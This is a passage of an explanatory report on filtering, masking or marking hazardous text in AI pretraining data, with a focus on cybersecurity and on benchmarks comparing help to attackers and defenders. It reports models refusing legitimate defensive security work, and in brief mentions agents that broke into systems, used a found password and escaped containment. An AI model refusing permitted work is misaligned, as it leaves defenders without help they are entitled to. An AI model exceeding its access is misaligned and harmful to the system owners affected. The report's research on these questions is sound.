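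This trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. When they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text partly made up for this, but it also reduced the models' other abilities.

The classifier also flags tokens about a subject, which may not be the tokens that teach a model an ability. A model could learn part of the ability from text that never mentions the subject, as some models learned from computer code how to calculate slopes.

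### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic tested filtering pretraining data to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of finding such text, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used language models to write some.

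Claude classified the synthetic documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a small classifier that scored 0.94. They also tried having Claude check the documents the small classifier flagged, but the model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think this may be because real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents, or because a short prompt couldn't convey their definition of harm.

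With the small classifier alone, the score on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so Chen and colleagues report the drop as a share of what the unfiltered model knew beyond that:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

The filtered model did not score significantly worse on tests of science, mathematics, code and general writing. The result supports filtering, but the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons that there wasn't much to remove.

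Filtering does not always work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which one version of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. They suggest that a filter's details can decide whether it works, but say developers publish too little about their filters to compare them closely.

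### Confining a subject to part of a model

Filters make mistakes because documents are hard to label. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that when the Deep Ignorance classifier was set to catch 98% of its target, only 44% of the documents it flagged were correct matches. They tested an alternative, selective gradient masking, which leaves the unwanted text in the corpus but controls which parameters learn from it.

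Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of those parameters for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change any parameter. Afterward, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed most of what the model had learned about biology.

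Wrong labels harm this method less than they harm filtering. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them too. In a smaller test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but deleting the reserved parameters reduced the model's Spanish to about the level an ordinary model would reach from 1 million tokens. However, the Wikipedia model needed 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because their models were far smaller than commercial ones.

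Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) later adapted the idea to finished models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. They added new experts, moved hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleted them. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a test of general knowledge by less than 3.

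Both methods can produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A developer could give vetted security professionals the full model, which keeps its hacking skills.

### How well the effect lasts

Removed knowledge can return if someone trains the model further. Researchers test this by training the model on either the removed subject or ordinary text and measuring how fast the knowledge comes back.

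O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, or about 300 million tokens. Defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research, cites this work and describes filtering as ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later.

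A tenfold increase in the cost of reversing a filter can still leave that cost low. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100, and they restored their own largest protein model for about $80. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtered model's advantage can disappear or reverse under other test conditions.

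On cost, O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text may be harder to get than computing time. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000. Suitable text on hacking would probably be easier to get, because much of the relevant writing is already public.

The amount of retraining needed also varies greatly between experiments. Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model took 92 million tokens to become as good at predicting biology text as an unfiltered one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text, and a model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up. Adding occasional pretraining steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text raised this to 2.09 million. The experiments used different subjects, corpora and training settings, so a token count from one of them is a poor guide to how much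 retraining would undo a filter on another subject.

If a company keeps its model's parameters private, retraining by outsiders is less of a concern than the company's own further training. Practice on hacking exercises can teach an agent skills that filtering had removed. A company that filters hacking text from pretraining and then rewards its agents for capturing flags in those exercises might end up with much of the ability it tried to avoid.

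### Knowledge and behavior

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviors. Casper and colleagues similarly find lasting effects from removing whole fields of science or engineering, but not from removing text on very specialized scientific topics or examples of simple tendencies such as toxicity.

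The evidence about behavior comes from the 4chan experiment and from *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to remove harmful text from pretraining data. In both, models pretrained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered models with the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models further and found that filtering didn't consistently help them resist harmful retraining either.

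O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't easily work out the facts. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire them from many kinds of text. A model may also need to understand a bad behavior to avoid it, but it can refuse to help make a weapon without knowing how to make one.

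This explanation fits the results but is still a hypothesis. The studies of knowledge mostly used factual questions, while the studies of behavior used prompts meant to provoke bad answers, so the different tests may explain some of the difference in results. Filtering can also change behavior. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment, though adding good examples lowered it more.

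That experiment also helps reconcile the safety report with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which reports evidence that curating pretraining data greatly affects both what models can do and how they tend to behave. Curation includes adding and rewriting text as well as removing it, so developers could greatly affect behavior through curation even if filtering alone did little.

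Chen and colleagues propose, as future work, filtering out papers that describe effective ways for an AI to cheat, deceive or sabotage, along with documents that encourage it to do so. They think this might make a model both less able and less inclined to misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning suggests that it should reduce the ability more than the inclination.

Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its pretraining data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

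A model can learn to refuse a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford think this is easy because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxic text is harder, since it uses ordinary words in a hostile way. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing topics within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease.

### Hacking skills and attackers' norms

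Hacking is a large technical domain, so a broad filter could probably reduce a model's knowledge of it. Specific facts should be easier to remove than general skills, which a model also learns from ordinary programming text. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of harmful and useful abilities that may be too closely connected for filtering to separate.

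The filters that worked best were broad. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of documents, and Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens. Filtering out only underground forums would remove far less, and most of the techniques discussed there would remain in other text.

Attackers' norms are more like the behaviors that filtering has struggled to remove. A model doesn't need technical knowledge to treat "access denied" as an obstacle to get around. It could learn to do this from ordinary office advice as well as from hackers' stories, and a filter that searches for technical terms would miss much of that text.

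Removing skills could prevent some attacks even if it doesn't change the model's norms. With less security knowledge, Irregular's analyst agent might not have found the flaw in the wiki. But the backup agent only used a password it found in a script, which takes little skill, so filtering would probably not have stopped it.

Filtering might also make it harder for an agent to recognise what it is allowed to do. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at drawing distinctions within medicine. If the same is true of hacking, an agent might refuse legitimate security work, or fail to notice when a permitted test had turned into an intrusion.

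## Filtering cybersecurity text: what defenders would lose

Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. An administrator checking whether a reported flaw affects a server may run the same test code an intruder would start from. An investigator reconstructing a break-in has to understand each command the intruder used. A model that had never read about attacks would be less useful for both tasks.

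Hugging Face met a milder form of this problem in July 2026, while its staff were responding to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading commercial models refused to help with critical defensive work. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran them itself. If developers had removed the relevant knowledge from every model, including the open ones, switching would not have helped.

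### Shared text and general skill

The biology filters worked partly because few people need the facts they removed. A model can write good software without knowing much virology, but hacking overlaps with programming far more than virology does. To find a flaw in a wiki's source code, an agent has to read the code, follow the data through it and notice a missing check. A programmer who fixes the flaw does the same. A filter that removed those skills would also make the model worse at programming.

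Anthropic's descriptions of its models support this. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it didn't specifically train the model for cyber tasks and that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains". It gives a similar explanation for Claude Sonnet 5. Both explanations are informed opinions, and Anthropic reports no experiment to support either. Even without special cyber training, a model's general pretraining data could include a lot of text about hacking.

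### The argument for teaching agents to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developers can't solve the problem by restricting what models know or say. They first note that a sophisticated attack used to take so much expert work that attackers either chose a few valuable targets or ran generic tools against many. Agents could tailor attacks to thousands of small, poorly maintained systems that weren't previously worth the effort.

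An attacker who works this way can afford to fail nearly every time. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns V, attacking pays whenever

p × V > c.

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and a success earns $2,000. The attacker then profits at any success rate above 0.1%. A filter that cut the rate from 1% to 0.5% would still leave the attacks very profitable. (These numbers are invented.)

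Zhuo and colleagues argue that the main risk comes from general reasoning and coding ability, which data filtering doesn't address. Many attacks don't depend on remembered exploits. A model can study a system, infer its weaknesses and work out an attack, even on software that never appeared in its training data. An agent with tools can also look up what the filter removed. The filter has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker needs only an occasional success.

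They find other safeguards inadequate too. Cheap fine-tuning can undo safety training, output filters can miss an attack made of harmless-looking steps, and access controls stop working once a model's weights are public. They conclude that defenders need their own offensive agents, just as companies need penetration testers, because ordinary tools for finding flaws don't predict which flaws attackers will use or how attackers will combine them.

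The plan starts with better tests, because existing ones leave out stages such as chaining exploits. Next, developers would train agents in cyber ranges, which are practice networks where software can check whether an attack worked. The strongest agents would stay in isolated, audited copies of real systems, with every action logged. Developers would use what these agents found to train separate defensive agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and would release only the defensive agents.

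The argument about general skill is convincing, but Zhuo and colleagues don't test it by filtering a model's training data. They also concede that good data on real attacks is hard to get and that agents use specialist security tools poorly. If so, specialist text and practice matter, and a model trained without either should be a weaker attacker. Their plan also depends on containment, which failed in OpenAI's July 2026 test.

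A developer that filters cybersecurity text from the training data of its public model could still train a separate, unfiltered model to serve as an offensive agent in cyber ranges.

### What partial removal could still achieve

Zhuo and colleagues assume a technically sophisticated attacker who lacks only labour. Many attackers are less capable, and those who can't debug a failed exploit or retrain a model depend on the model's existing knowledge. They may gain a lot from a strong model. Saebo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight from Claude Mythos Preview. Filtering out ready-made exploits for known flaws might remove some of that help.

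Slowing attackers can also be worthwhile even if they still profit. In the example above, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.5% would halve the number of victims for the same number of attempts. The attacker could respond by making twice as many attempts, but the extra ones would cost money and give defenders more chances to notice.

Filtering has an advantage for open-weight models. Zhuo and colleagues point out that safeguards fail when attackers control the model. This is a serious objection to safety training and output filters, but less so to data filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of their biology filter lasted through long retraining. The effect would probably fade faster for hacking, because replacement text and practice exercises are easier to find.

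A filter might also weaken a model's bad norms by removing text that treats every barrier as a puzzle, though filtering has worked better on knowledge than on habits. But a crude filter would remove penetration testers' writing about permission and scope, which could teach a model where to stop.

No published experiment seems to have measured any of these benefits for hacking text, so their size is unknown.

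### Marking hacking text instead of removing it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose leaving dangerous text in the training data and labelling it. They continue pretraining a finished model on documents in which a special marker comes before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model leaves the marker out, so users normally get refusals.

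For cybersecurity, they began with a collection of hacking documents released with the WMDP tests. They used keywords to sort sentences into "practical" ones, about hands-on attack work, and "non-practical" ones, which were conceptual or defensive. A small language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other:

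direction = average(practical) − average(non-practical).

A sentence's hazard score is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's vector and this direction. A score near 1 means the sentence closely resembles the practical group. Sentences that scored above 0.20 were marked, and these made up 34.9% of the total.

The keywords show how hard it is to separate attack from defence. The practical list contains the names of attack tools, but also ordinary C functions such as printf and malloc, debuggers, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. It includes CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers that defenders use to look up a flaw and its patch. A sentence with one of these words isn't automatically marked, since the keywords only set the direction. But the direction runs from conceptual to hands-on writing, and a lot of defensive work is hands-on, so a defender's notes on analysing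 malware could score as high as an attacker's.

Lee and colleagues trained on these documents:

| Type of document | Number |
|---|---:|
| Hacking documents with marked sentences | 849 |
| Other security documents, without marks | 4,173 |
| Wikipedia text | 15,272 |

In their biology experiments, Wikipedia text alone was enough to preserve the model's general knowledge. In the cybersecurity experiments, they added nearly five unmarked security documents for every marked one, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse both. For the same reason, they added 2,979 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data, alongside 2,000 hazardous questions with answers and 2,000 with refusals. A developer who wants a model to refuse attackers and still help defenders may therefore need to train it on more security text.

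They tested the cyber version on Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and present the results as a graph. Across the range it covered, the marked model answered more computer-security exam questions correctly than the rival methods did at the same accuracy on hazardous questions. It also did better on computer science and general knowledge. They don't put numbers on the advantage in cybersecurity, but they do for biology, where the model was the same size:

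| Treatment | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Biology and general questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, which disrupts knowledge in a finished model | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Marking preserved far more useful knowledge than refusal training did, though it beat RMU by only a few points. But when the models had to write out their answers, the marked model still refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48.2% after refusal training. A security model that behaved similarly would refuse to help many defenders.

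Another experiment tested whether hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse more precisely. Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers that the model learned to give after the marker, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones (a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). This fits the 4chan experiment and Rathi and Radford's results with filtered medical text. Defenders need models to make this distinction because most of their questions fall inside the restricted subject.

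The paper doesn't compare marking with filtering a model's original pretraining data, so it can't show which is better. It also tested question answering, not agentic tasks. A company that runs its own model can control the marker, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model could supply it themselves, so marking offers little protection there. When the researchers supplied the marker at the start of the answer, accuracy on hazardous biology questions went back up to 80.4%.

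### What developers say they filter

Developers have disclosed more about filtering biology than about filtering hacking. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it removed harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight models. It reused GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Neither description of the filtering mentions hacking.

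For cyber risk, OpenAI relied on a test instead. In August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as good at attacks as possible, and the model still fell short of the level the company classes as "High". Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about newer ones.

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. It says in its announcement that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It doesn't say whether it filtered text, left out hacking exercises or did something else. The model's cyber skills were weaker than those of Mythos Preview, but its general performance was also weaker, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), so the gap doesn't show that the efforts worked.

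Anthropic also gave Opus 4.7 safeguards that block high-risk requests, and invited security professionals to apply for an exemption. Such safeguards can measurably affect test results. According to Anthropic, the next version, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but about the same with them. A company can lift such a block for a hospital's security team, but it can't quickly add knowledge that a model never learned.

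Avoiding some kinds of training may limit a model's cyber skill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, observes that Opus 5 rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 on many general tests but is worse at cyber offence, which he attributes partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If he is right, cyber skill doesn't depend only on general ability. But that training could have been hacking practice, in which case removing text might not have the same effect.

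The most explicit claim about excluding hacking text comes from Reflection AI, an American company that released an open-weight model called Beam. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company says it curated the training data to exclude collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' operational know-how. But it may have excluded this text only from later training, because elsewhere in the report the company lists its pretraining safety filters as covering duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and says that filters for individual harms will come in future.

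Beam can still hack. Irregular, the company that ran the simulated office, tested it on 50 capture-the-flag challenges that have never been published, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved more of the hard ones than all but one of the models tested, but failed the single expert challenge. The exclusions may have lowered these scores, but Reflection AI has no unfiltered version of Beam to test that against. They didn't prevent Beam from learning to attack. It had plenty of other ways to learn, since more than a third of its pretraining data, about 8.4 trillion tokens, was code, and its later training included working in a command-line terminal.

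### Measuring lost help and risky help together

CyberDualEval measures how much a model could help both attackers and defenders. A score on hacking challenges shows only what it could do for an attacker, and a model can look perfectly safe on a refusal test by refusing everything, including requests from defenders. The benchmark's 430 vulnerable programs include 135 from the Exploit Database, the archive that began with str0ke. For each program, the model gets three separate requests: to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and to write a working exploit.

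Saebo and colleagues count every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify because some only crash a program, while others give an intruder control. Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much work an attacker would still have to do, with 4 meaning almost none. The main analysis treats scores of 1 and 2 as safe.

| Request | Safe | Risky |
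|---|---:|---:|
| Explain a flaw | 430 | 0 |
| Write a proof of concept | 157 | 273 |
| Write an exploit | 0 | 430 |
| Total | 587 | 703 |

To check the scores, two models were given a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With a proof of concept that scored 4, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. With a proof of concept that scored 3, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14 without one. The score therefore seems to track how much a proof of concept helps an attacker.

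The benchmark gives each model two main scores. *Safe utility* is the share of safe requests that the model completes correctly, and *threat* is the same share for risky requests. Saebo and colleagues calculated both on the 401 requests whose results they could check automatically. Either score can be low because the model refused requests or because it lacked the skill to complete them.

None of the ten models did well at both helping with safe requests and refusing risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also 28–62% of the safe ones. These five refused every request for a proof of concept, however harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strictest, and refused about half of the requests that involved only finding and explaining a flaw. The three open-weight models almost never refused, and had the highest scores for both safe utility (62–68%) and threat (59–64%).

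The other two closed models helped with some risky requests but were poor at distinguishing them from safe ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. Explaining the purpose of a request didn't help much either. When a prompt described the user as a student, a defender, a penetration tester or a benchmark researcher, Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests than with no explanation.

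These results don't measure what defenders would lose if pretraining data were filtered. The companies' separate filters, or switching to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, and the model itself declining accounted for the rest. Companies could therefore restore much of the lost help by improving those filters, without retraining anything.

Researchers could use the same two scores to test a data filter by training one model with the hacking text and one without, then comparing them with refusals switched off. The filter would be a good trade if threat fell by 30 points and safe utility by only 5, but if both fell by 30, it would just have made the model worse at security.

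The experts' disagreements suggest that the filter would be hard to build. When two of them scored the same proof of concept, they gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and 17.6% of the time they disagreed about whether it was safe or risky, even though they had a specific program and detailed instructions to go by. A filter would have to make similar judgements about millions of web pages, often with less context. Each model attempted each request only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

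### Researchers who publish less

Defenders could lose access to hacking text even if no developer filters it. Fussell, the IBM security specialist who warned that public research becomes training data, predicts that researchers will move their most advanced work into invitation-only chat groups and other private channels, where AI companies can't collect it. He sees early signs of this in some conference speakers, who describe a technique without releasing all the code, and some toolmakers, who give new tools only to people they know.

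Fussell expects the basic material that today's professionals learned from to stay public. New techniques, unpatched flaws and the tools that matter most in real work would become harder to find. Newcomers would struggle more to enter the field, because a web search would no longer turn up the most valuable knowledge. Security vendors that build their detection systems from public research would have to pay for private partnerships.

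He also sees gains. Penetration testers' best techniques would work for longer, and unskilled attackers would fall further behind professionals. Defenders inside the trusted groups would get earlier and more detailed information than they now get from public sources. But these gains would go mostly to people who are already well connected. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software is unlikely to be invited, and the attackers Zhuo and colleagues worry about would have good reason to target both.

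Secrecy would harm people more than data filtering would. Filtering keeps a text out of a model but leaves it on the web, where students can still read it and vendors can still use it to write detection rules. Sharing the text only through a private channel would keep it from students and vendors as well as the model. Secrecy could also weaken the pressure on software makers that Schneier described.

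Researchers still have strong reasons to publish, including reputation and jobs. But if Fussell's prediction is right, public hacking text will become older and more basic. Filtering it would then do less to stop new attacks, while beginners and small defenders would still depend on that text.
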